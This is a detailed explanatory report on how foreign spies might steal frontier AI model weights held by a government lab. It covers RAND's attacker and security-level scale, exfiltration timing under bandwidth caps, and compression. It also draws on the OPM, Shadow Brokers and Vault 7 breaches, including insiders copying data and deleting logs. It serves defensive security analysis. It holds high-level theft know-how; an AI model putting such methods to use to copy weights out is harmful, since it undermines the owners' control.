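# Government-held frontier AI model weights as targets for foreign espionage

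## What state-held model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and the largest may have a trillion or more. The weights encode nearly all of the model's knowledge and abilities. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable computers can run or alter the model.

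Private companies train today's frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. A government could do the same, for example through a state safety lab, a government-funded body that trains its own frontier models to study their safety. Foreign intelligence services would have good reason to want such a lab's model weights, and it isn't obvious whether a government would guard them better or worse than a company. Governments have armed guards, secrecy laws and spies, but they have also lost the personnel files of millions of employees and their own agencies' hacking tools. No state-trained frontier model has a public security record, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

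### What the thief gets

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights by the US research organisation RAND. It argues that weights are more of a concern than training data or code because everything expensive that goes into a model ends up in them. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the price of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). These figures are a couple of years old, but training costs so much more than running the model that their age hardly matters.

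The thief also escapes supervision. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what people ask the model, refuse some requests and ban the worst users, but it cannot do this to someone who runs the model on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on models with published weights "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen private model. A theft from a state safety lab could be worse than one from a company, since people who study dangerous behaviour have reason to keep versions of a model with no safeguards.

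A thief who copies the weights does not get the staff, the data or the machinery for building the next model, so the copy loses value as newer models appear. But as a shortcut to the present frontier, copying the weights is better than the alternatives. One of these, distillation, trains a second model on the first one's outputs and reproduces only some of its abilities.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, and the lab's model runs as before. The only traces are in access logs and network records, which a skilled intruder may be able to avoid or erase. The lab cannot disable the stolen copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the weights run without the lab's help, even after it retires its own copy.

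### How long the copying takes

Frontier models are big files, and this gives the defender something to work with. Take a model of one trillion parameters (for present purposes, another word for weights) stored at two bytes each. The file is 2 terabytes (TB). Network speeds count bits, eight to the byte, so the thief has to move 16 trillion bits:

- At 1 gigabit per second, that takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
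- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A cap on the total traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights can lengthen the theft from an evening to half a year, regardless of who the thief is or how they got in. The cap has to be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could otherwise remove it.

At six bytes per English word, a cap of 1 megabit per second still lets through about 20,000 words every second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers reading a model's answers but far too little for a public service with millions of users. A state lab without customers could therefore work under a limit that would put a company out of business. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits work in practice. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought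 them both ineffective and crippling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs, with the aim of making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

The 185-day estimate assumes that the thief sends the weights out over the network. An insider could avoid the traffic limit by carrying them out of the building, since two terabytes fit on a portable drive smaller than a paperback. The estimate also assumes that the thief wants the file at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that he doesn't need it. Copying time is proportional to file size, so a thief who could compress the weights tenfold and accept some damage would cut the 185 days to about 18.

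Even the full 185 days gives less protection than it seems to, because advanced state-backed intruders usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. A slow connection allows more time to notice the theft, but that helps little if nobody is looking.

### Attackers and levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should hold it off.

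| | Attackers (OC) | Protection (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders; comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million | Likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
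| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies, on standard operations | Likely stops most of those operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most | Could plausibly claim to stop most of those operations |

The sums for OC1 and OC3 appear in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the scale to criminal hacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the RAND definition that gives the OC2 figure, and fairly criticizes the scheme for attaching no number to "likely". Two security teams could both claim SL3 and mean quite different odds. At SL5 the promise is weaker still, going from "likely" to something a defender could plausibly claim.

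The classes describe operations and only loosely correspond to countries. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they save OC5 operations for a few targets. The same foreign service could therefore attack the same weights at either level, depending on how badly it wanted them. If state ownership made a model a higher priority for a rival, protection that had been good enough when a company held the weights might no longer be sufficient.

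RAND catalogued 38 ways of getting at weights, from cracked passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins, and judged eight of them feasible for states but out of reach for the lower classes, OC1 to OC3. States also have more money and staff. RAND notes that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. He was addressing the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's budget, so the figure deserves some caution, but nobody doubts that the real number is large.

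The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how well anyone can defend against such attackers. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but at the top of the scale, some said SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Three designs for a state lab

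What state-held model weights are and who might steal them depend largely on which kind of lab the government would build. Three designs cover most of the possibilities.

The first is a **civilian agency on unclassified networks**. It would resemble an ordinary government office with unusually powerful computers. It would have internet access, commercial suppliers, staff who publish and travel, and foreign colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the closest existing equivalent, although it tests other developers' models and does not train frontier models. Such an agency could hire easily, but it would be exposed to most of the same attacks as a company, perhaps with less money for security engineers.

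A **contractor-run national laboratory** is a site that the government owns and a university or company operates under contract, such as Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Secret and open research go on at the same site, under different rules and on separate networks. This gives the lab experience with secrets and a supply of vetted staff, but someone has to police the boundaries between the secret and open networks and between the contractor and the state.

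In a **fully classified programme**, the weights and most of the work on them would be classified, meaning that the government restricts them, by law or order, to people who hold a security clearance and need to know them. Such a programme would probably also keep its weights behind an air gap, on computers with no network connection to the outside world. An air gap makes theft much harder but doesn't rule it out, and RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

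Little has been written about how securely any of these could hold frontier models. For the classified design, the closest work is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers a US project under direct government control to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise. She includes weight theft among the crises for which it should have a response plan ready, so she does not assume that government control would be enough to prevent theft.

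### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those leaks became public knowledge, whereas a spy would want to keep a stolen copy secret.

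One incident since then comes close. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the attackers as cybercriminals who took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, writes more specifically that Fireworks confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' incomplete model weights. The Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights among the compromised data, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, mentions partially created models.

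The breach is confirmed and involved weights, but no theft of a frontier model has been confirmed. None of these accounts identifies the models, and the weights were incomplete. Fireworks is best known for serving models whose weights are already public, so the customers' files may well have been adaptations of those. None of the accounts points to a foreign state either. As of mid-November 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a complete set of frontier weights, by a spy or anyone else.

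### Why breach counts are not rates

Counts of known breaches don't reliably show whether governments or companies do worse, because government and company breaches become known in different ways.

Governments hide losses of classified material, sometimes for decades, because the thief could learn from an admission what the victim has noticed. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

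Companies keep quiet about breaches for other reasons, and the law often lets them. An intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the technical details of their models. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which draws on New York Times reporting, the company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the forum held no customer data. The story came out more than a year later. A company could give the same reason for not disclosing a theft of weights, since those might contain no customer data either.

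Even an honest announcement can be wrong at first. According to 林, Fireworks said in its first notice in October that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, but a month later it reported unauthorised access to both. Anyone who had counted the incident in October would have put it in the wrong category.

People in the field know that the record of incidents is thin. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security most needs, and better sharing of incident information ranked second in importance. Several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI labs, which is a reason to discount some of their recommendations, but this one is hard to dispute.

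Undetected thefts appear in neither record, and they are likely to include the most skilful ones. An organisation with better monitoring will also find more of its own breaches, so it may look less secure than a careless one.

Public counts of thefts can mislead if governments and companies disclose them at different rates. Suppose a government and a company each suffer ten serious thefts, but the government discloses one and the company discloses five. The company would appear to have suffered five times as many thefts as the government. Nobody knows the real disclosure rates or how many attempts governments and companies have blocked, so there is no way to correct the count.

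## The Office of Personnel Management breach

Because breach counts are so inconclusive, it is more useful to study individual cases in which investigators have published how the thieves got in. One of the best documented is the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department, in 2014 and 2015. OPM was a civilian agency with an unclassified network, and it held files that foreign intelligence services badly wanted. The breach is therefore a close precedent for a state safety lab set up as an ordinary civilian agency.

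The fullest account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee. Partisanship may explain some of its tone, since it blamed a Democratic administration. But OPM's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, had made many of the same complaints for years before anyone knew of the theft.

### The intruder OPM watched and the one it missed

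On 20 March 2014, the government's computer emergency team warned OPM that someone was copying data out of its network. OPM chose to watch the intruder rather than remove them immediately, and did so for two months with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report*.

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) records that the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1, took documents during the weeks of monitoring. The documents described the systems that held OPM's background investigations, the files that investigators compile on people who apply for security clearances. A witness told the committee that they may have included account names, machine names and network addresses.

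On 7 May a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in as an employee of KeyPoint, which carried out background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, and OPM noticed none of this. FCW's *IG details OPM contractor's security flaws* (2016) reports that KeyPoint's chief executive later confirmed that the intruders had used a KeyPoint employee's login.

By late May, X1 had loaded keystroke-logging software onto the computers of several database administrators and was getting close to the clearance files. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, OPM carried out an expulsion plan called the "Big Bang" on 27 May. The plan removed X1, but X2 remained in the network.

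In June, X2 reached the servers that supported background investigations, and probably OPM's mainframe too. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, dates the first theft of clearance files to 3 July, and the theft continued into August. In July, OPM told the press that the spring intruder had taken no personal information. In October, the hackers moved on to a data centre at the Department of the Interior where OPM kept its personnel records, which they stole on 15 December. They stole the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015.

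On 15 April 2015, a contractor on OPM's security team raised the alarm about traffic connected with opmsecurity.org, a website registered to Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America. X2 had been inside the network for at least 343 days. Investigators later traced the campaign against the clearance files back to December 2013 and found malware showing that someone had been in the network as early as July 2012.

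Several people have claimed credit for the discovery. The security company CyTech reportedly found the malware during a product demonstration at OPM, but that took place on 21 April, six days after the alarm. It seems clear that OPM's own employees found neither intruder. An outside party spotted X1, and a contractor spotted X2.

The House Oversight Committee thought the breaches by X1 and X2 were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If they were, X1 may have collected the maps that X2 used. *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) relays an official timeline that shows the theft of clearance and personnel files as one sustained attack. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the "leading suspect". China called the speculation irresponsible and unscientific.

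### What the thieves took

OPM announced on 4 June 2015 that hackers had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. On 9 July it announced the theft of background-investigation files covering 21.5 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) divides the 21.5 million into 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. The count of stolen fingerprints later rose from 1.1 million sets to 5.6 million.

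*Cyber Aware Case Study*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the same three final figures. The figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The fingerprints belong to people among the 21.5 million. The usual total for the whole breach is about 22 million people, so most of the people in the personnel records must also have been in the investigation files.

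The count of stolen fingerprints grew fivefold after OPM announced the breach, much as Fireworks AI's account of its losses grew in the month after its first notice. The House report attributed OPM's limited view of traffic on its own systems to poor security tools and "sloppy cyber hygiene". A lab with such limited visibility could know it had an intruder without knowing whether the weights had been stolen.

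### Why it was so easy

OPM's oldest security problem was that nobody was fully in charge, and each programme office ran its own computer systems. Michael Esser, who ran the inspector general's audits, told Congress that the people responsible for security in those offices often had no security background and did the work on top of another full-time job (*Statement of Michael R. Esser*, 2015). The audits had found missing security policies in 2007 and missing central management in 2009. OPM's director ordered a central team in 2012. Two years later it had four security officers, who covered 17 of the agency's 47 major systems, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014).

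With responsibility scattered like this, OPM had no complete list of its own servers and databases. Its tool for spotting suspicious events received data from only 80 percent of the major systems. X2 had working login credentials, but OPM's scanning software lacked the right ones for some of its vulnerability scans, so those scans failed.

The auditors also found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without valid authorisation in 2014. Federal rules required each system to pass a full security assessment before it could operate, and again every three years. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting down the 11 systems. OPM shut down none of them and replied that it would keep authorisations current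 without interrupting its operations.

Lapsed authorisations probably deserve less blame than they usually get. The audit came out in November 2014, three months after the clearance files were stolen, so acting on it immediately would have saved only the personnel records and the fingerprints. The inspector general's own office partly owned one of the 11 systems, and its auditors later conceded, in a passage quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, that a system without authorisation is not necessarily insecure, but is much more likely to contain undiscovered weaknesses. Esser's explanation for the lapses, that the officials who owned the systems faced no consequences for missing the deadline, matters more for a future lab.

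The lack of two-factor login best explains the breach. Two-factor login requires something besides a password, in this case a staff identity card. The White House budget office had required it on all federal systems by the start of fiscal year 2012. Three years later, more than 95 percent of OPM's workstations required the card, but none of its 47 major applications did. Information Security Buzz, relaying the House report, says that only 1 percent of user accounts required it. Both figures can be true, because a card reader on an office computer doesn't stop someone who logs in from elsewhere with a stolen password, as X2 did. The committee concluded that two-factor login for remote users would have cut off X2's continued access.

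OPM also had many old systems, which often can't run newer protections, on a network that had never had a secure design. On 22 April 2015, a week after the discovery, OPM's chief information officer told Congress that the agency's "antiquated technologies" might even have helped it a little in the previous year's theft. OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2015, or about 33 cents for each person in the stolen investigation files. This was the least of any agency in the committee's table. The Small Business Administration spent $10 million and NASA $107 million.

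OPM listed 23 steps it had taken to improve security under its director, Katherine Archuleta, including two-factor login for users with special privileges. But the 2014 audit still repeated recommendations from 2010, 2011 and 2013. Archuleta resigned in July 2015. The House committee blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". That verdict is mostly fair, though it also deflects blame from Congress, which approves OPM's budget.

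### Anthem and the contractors

These could be the faults of a government or just of a large organisation. The health insurer Anthem offers a rough test, because hackers breached it during the same months and took records on almost 79 million people.

The Anthem breach closely resembled the one at OPM. Intruders got in around February 2014, after an employee of an Anthem subsidiary fell for a phishing email, and stayed for about 11 months, as X2 did at OPM. The US health department, which settled with Anthem for $16 million in 2018, said the company had not carried out a company-wide risk analysis, did too little to review activity on its systems and had inadequate access controls. These findings are very similar to those of OPM's audits, even though Anthem was a rich company with strong commercial reasons to protect its customers.

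Anthem handled the end of its breach better than OPM did. It caught the thieves in January 2015 while they were still active, and told the public about a week later. OPM took seven weeks to announce the loss of the personnel records and twelve to announce the loss of the clearance files.

Private companies in OPM's line of work were no more secure than OPM. The login that X2 used came from KeyPoint, and an audit of the firm produced 15 recommendations. Hackers also broke into USIS, which ran background checks for the Department of Homeland Security. Krebs on Security's *Catching Up on the OPM Breach* (2015) reports that USIS had to offer credit monitoring to 27,000 of the department's employees.

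A handful of breaches is a poor sample, but it gives little reason to think that OPM failed because it was a government agency. The clearer difference from private companies is that OPM couldn't turn its auditors away, although it could go years without following their advice. OPM's inspector general also audits insurers that cover federal workers, and in 2013 Anthem refused to let it run standard vulnerability scans, citing corporate policy. The public learned about Anthem's failings largely because the company held medical data, which the law protects. An AI company that lost only its weights might never have to account for the loss publicly.

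### What clearance files tell a spy

A foreign service that holds the stolen files knows whom the government trusts with secrets and has a record of each person's weaknesses, which is a concern for any lab that vets its staff. IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM Hack* quotes James Comey, then director of the FBI, as saying that his own clearance form listed "every place I've lived since I was 18", his family, his foreign travel and his substantial contacts with foreigners. The files also record drug use, alcohol abuse, money trouble and treatment for mental health problems. A foreign service can use this information to choose whom to approach, write them a convincing email or look up their relatives abroad.

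The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers did not appear in OPM's records. Someone who compared the stolen files with a list of diplomats at an American embassy could suspect that those missing from the files were CIA officers. The CIA pulled a number of officers out of the US embassy in Beijing after the breach for this reason, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Krebs on Security.

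The damage also lasts because the government cannot replace stolen fingerprints as it can passwords, and the fingerprints could expose someone who later travels under another name. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the data would keep its value until the people in it "age off".

The hackers who copied clearance records might also have been able to change them, which would have made the breach worse. Krebs reports that a source in the intelligence community asked whether the hackers could have granted clearances to their own recruits. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of tampering but noted the view that such changes could have gone undetected as far back as 2012.

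A state safety lab would presumably want its researchers cleared, and every clearance would add a file to a database outside the lab's control. A spy who could not get past the lab's air gap could steal those files from another agency and look for a researcher with gambling debts to exploit. The Defense Department, which spends far more on security than OPM did, has since taken over the background investigations, but the files are just as attractive a target.

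Vetting creates files that a foreign service can steal, but this is probably not a reason to give it up. Investigators turn away some of the people a foreign service would most like to recruit. Blackmail also works less well on someone whose employer already knew about an affair or a debt when it hired them. Companies that don't use clearances create fewer of these files, but they also know less about their own staff.

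### How much of this applies to weights

According to public accounts, little about the breach required an attacker from the top of RAND's scale. The thieves probably worked for a very capable state, but they got in with a contractor's password, which would also have worked for a competent criminal. A civilian lab that protected its weights with ordinary office security would be repeating OPM's mistake with a more valuable target.

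X2 was inside OPM's network for 343 days before the alarm on 15 April. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection capped at 1 megabit per second would take 185 days, so an intruder with that much time could have taken the whole file with five months to spare.

In other ways, a new lab's task would be easier than OPM's. OPM's network had grown over decades to handle pensions, insurance, recruitment and other work, and nobody had designed it to protect a single asset. Thousands of people, including outside contractors, needed the records for their daily work. Very few people need a raw copy of a model's weights, so a lab could put the file on a small number of machines, keep an accurate list of them and refuse all remote logins.

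OPM also isn't representative of the whole US government. The intelligence agencies kept their own clearance database, Scattered Castles, and reportedly refused to merge it with OPM's because they feared hackers would get in. US officials later said the breach had not affected it. The more secretive agencies seem to have recognised and avoided the danger, so OPM's failure is much better evidence about the security of a civilian AI lab than of a classified one.

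### Civilian agencies since the breach

OPM's security improved slowly after the breach was discovered. In fiscal 2015, its inspector general counted up to 23 major systems without valid authorisation, more than before the discovery. Edwards's *Inspector General* (2016) put the number at 18 or more a year later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Information Security* (2017) that OPM had completed 11 of the 19 fixes that the government's emergency team had recommended.

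The most recent audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025), found strong two-factor login in place for ordinary users, including those who connect remotely. This blocks the route X2 used to get in. But the auditors rated the agency's overall security at level 2 out of 5, which means it has written policies but does not apply them consistently. Of 55 systems, 19 did not meet the basic standard for logging. The auditors also found more than 740 security controls across 35 systems that fell short in whole or in part, but only 208 plans were open for tracking such problems.

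A year earlier OPM had reached level 3, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The drop may not mean much, because the auditors used a revised framework in 2025 and OPM's average of 2.49 was 0.01 points below a score that earned level 3 in individual areas. The logging gaps are more worrying, since poor visibility kept X2 hidden.

Staffing is a newer problem. *The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Top Management Challenges* (2025), by OPM's Office of the Inspector General, says the agency was on course to lose more than 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, by the end of that year. Between 2022 and 2024, OPM had cut its backlog of old computer-security recommendations from 264 to 131, with the help of a coordinator who followed up on them. The coordinator and several supporting staff have since left or moved to other work, and OPM has not replaced them. The inspector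 general thinks the backlog may soon grow again.

Other civilian agencies have similar trouble. NASA is perhaps the best comparison for an AI lab, because it does advanced research and employs many engineers. It reached level 3 in fiscal 2025, which is still too low to count as effective, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025). The Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas that year, FedScoop reports. In July 2026, auditors of the Department of Veterans Affairs found long-standing weaknesses in access controls, monitoring and background investigations. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, but Agency Disagrees* reports the department's reply that the findings don't fully reflect its current security.

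These ratings are crude because they measure procedures more than resistance to attack and cover only unclassified systems. The trade press also tends to write about the agencies that fail. AI companies face no equivalent public audit, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no scores to compare with NASA's 3. But a civilian government AI lab would probably have to hire and budget under much the same rules as these agencies, many of which still have trouble with basic security more than ten years after the OPM breach.

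## The loss of NSA and CIA hacking tools

The US intelligence agencies stored their clearance files separately from OPM's, but they have also suffered large thefts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) both write software for breaking into computers abroad. Like model weights, these tools are files that take great skill to make but almost no effort to copy, and a thief can use them as well as the agency that made them. In the 2010s both agencies lost large collections of these tools, despite security clearances, guards and classified networks. No other public case more closely resembles a theft of model weights from a government lab.

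### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a batch of NSA hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Fortune (2016) reported that the tools targeted firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, from Cisco, Juniper and other companies. The tools' names matched NSA programmes that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had exposed in 2013. According to Popular Science's *Who Hacked The NSA?* (2016), the batch was 234 megabytes, small enough to fit on a CD, while two terabytes of model weights would be about 8,500 times larger.

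The group kept publishing until April 2017, when it released a large final cache that included EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on victims' computers and demanded a ransom. EternalBlue also helped spread NotPetya, which wrecked company networks around the world that June. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars.

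Because Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, before the final cache came out, people who updated promptly were safe from EternalBlue, but there is no equivalent fix for stolen weights.

How the Shadow Brokers got the tools is not publicly known. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the thieves had probably kept them for about three years. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, described the common guess that Russian hackers found them on a staging server, a computer outside the NSA's own network. Four people with direct knowledge of the US investigation told Reuters (2016) that investigators were focusing on a similar theory, that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer. By July 2017, however, investigators were contacting former NSA employees in search of a disgruntled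 insider, according to IBTimes UK.

Schneier originally suspected Russia, but in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017) he pointed out a problem with that theory. The tools were worth far more to a spy agency while nobody knew it had them, so it was unclear why one would publish them.

Ten years later, the public evidence doesn't settle which theory is right, though the answer matters a lot for an AI lab. If the files came from a staging server, the NSA's classified network may have been secure, and the agency lost the tools because it took them outside that network to use them. If an insider took the files, the classified network's security failed.

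### Copying a tool by watching it work

At least one other group had some of the same tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* presents evidence that a hacking group of that name was using them by 31 March 2016, first against a target in Hong Kong and an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), a follow-up for the security company Check Point, describes the group as allegedly Chinese.

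Buckeye's version of one NSA tool could attack newer releases of Windows than the version that later leaked could. Buckeye delivered it with its own exploit program, which used a Windows flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about. The group never used the NSA's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it had only part of the collection.

Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic. A badly secured NSA server or a rogue insider could also explain it, but those explanations fit the technical evidence less well. In a press release reproduced in Scoop's *Symantec Threat Intelligence*, the company said it had never before seen a group recover unknown tools from an attack and use them against others, although people had long discussed the possibility.

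US prosecutors charged three alleged members of Buckeye in November 2017, but indicting or arresting thieves does not eliminate copies of what they stole, and someone was still using the tools in September 2018.

A hacking tool has to reach its target to be useful, so each use gives the victim a chance to study it. But a model's weights can stay on the lab's own machines while only the model's answers leave. The closest equivalent to Buckeye's method is distillation, which uses those answers to train another model and also yields a partial copy. A state lab that kept its model for its own researchers would be much less exposed to distillation than a company with millions of customers, and less exposed than the NSA's hackers were to having their tools copied. It would lose this advantage if the government began running the model on outside computers for other agencies or for operations abroad.

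### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing CIA hacking tools and manuals under the name Vault 7. Fortune (2024) reports that the files showed how the CIA hacked Apple and Android phones and how it had tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. The source was Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that made the tools.

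The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarises the evidence from his trials. In March 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after disputes with a colleague. In April, he used his system administrator privileges to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The managers noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of administrator privileges from the developers to another division.

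This response was sensible, but it missed access that Schulte had already opened. On the evening of 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he copied the unit's tool archives from the backups and deleted hundreds of log files to hide what he had done. He then sent the archives to WikiLeaks from home. The CIA lost the files even though it had identified the right person, the misconduct and more or less the right remedy within three weeks.

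Schulte's first trial ended in March 2020 with convictions for contempt of court and lying to the FBI. In July 2022 a second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak, and a third convicted him in 2023 over images of child sexual abuse. Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in February 2024, most of it for the CIA leak. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the agency hundreds of millions of dollars.

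Schulte also leaked from jail, using smuggled phones to email a reporter classified details about the CIA's network and the size of its hacking teams. Staff at an AI lab could likewise disclose training methods from memory, but nobody could memorise a model's trillion weights.

### What the CIA found when it looked

An internal CIA task force finished its review of the theft in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden (2020) attached a redacted but unusually frank excerpt to a letter complaining to the director of national intelligence about weak security across the intelligence agencies.

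The CIA's task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It could not be more exact because the development network did not record what users did. For a two-terabyte model, that range runs from less than a tenth of the file to seventeen copies of it. If the thief could compress the model tenfold, to 200 gigabytes, even the lower figure would be nearly enough for a complete copy.

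Day-to-day security on the network was poor. Users shared administrator passwords, removable media such as USB drives had no effective controls, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The unit had not restricted most of its sensitive tools to the people who needed them, and it had no plans for limiting the damage if the tools leaked.

The CIA's development network was certified and met every agency requirement at the time, whereas OPM's auditors had complained about systems that ran without valid authorisation. The task force blamed a split between the CIA's main office network, which was well protected, and the "mission systems" that operational units built for themselves because they wanted speed. Nobody had the authority to secure all of these systems, so nobody was accountable for them, and OPM had much the same problem.

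A state AI lab could easily repeat this mistake. Its training cluster would be a mission system in the CIA's sense, used by researchers in a hurry and overseen by managers who care most about results, so the lab's model weights might end up less protected than its email.

The CIA learned of its loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost eleven months after the theft. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept quiet, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on its mission systems. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that none have been stolen, whether a company or a government holds them.

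The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the "Gold folder", where the unit kept the finished versions of its tools. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and its size of several terabytes, roughly that of a large model, made it harder to take out. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when newer ones in the folder would have been easier to exploit, which suggests it didn't have the newer ones.

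This is the closest the public record comes to a test of whether file size protects secrets from an insider, and the result is mildly encouraging. But the agency had no proper logs and inferred the result from what WikiLeaks published. Better protection may also have mattered more than file size.

### Taking work home

Harold Martin took far more material than any known leaker. Between 1993 and 2016 he worked for at least seven private companies as a contractor at a number of government agencies. From the late 1990s until August 2016 he took home classified papers and digital files and kept them in his house and car, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Some were marked as sensitive compartmented information, which only a small group may see, even among people with top-secret clearances.

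CyberScoop puts Harold Martin's collection at up to 50 terabytes, as much data as 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. The case shows that size alone won't stop a patient insider. But he built up the collection over about two decades, so it doesn't show that anyone could take 50 terabytes in a week.

Martin's hoarding ended in the month the Shadow Brokers appeared, but prosecutors charged him only with keeping the material. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reports that officials never found proof that he shared it with anyone. The government argued in court that even without such proof, it often has to treat such material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes involved. A lab could face the same problem if it found a copy of its weights in an employee's garage and couldn't tell who else had accessed it.

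Nghia Pho's case is less famous but perhaps more relevant, because he was a developer in the NSA's own hacking unit. He took top-secret material home from 2010 until March 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, and was sentenced to 66 months. The US attorney said Pho had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives, at great cost.

### The NSA's reforms after Snowden

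By the time Pho stopped, the NSA had been tightening its defences against insiders for almost two years. Snowden had copied about 1.5 million documents before he left in May 2013, and in June the agency began Secure-the-Net, a programme of 40 security measures.

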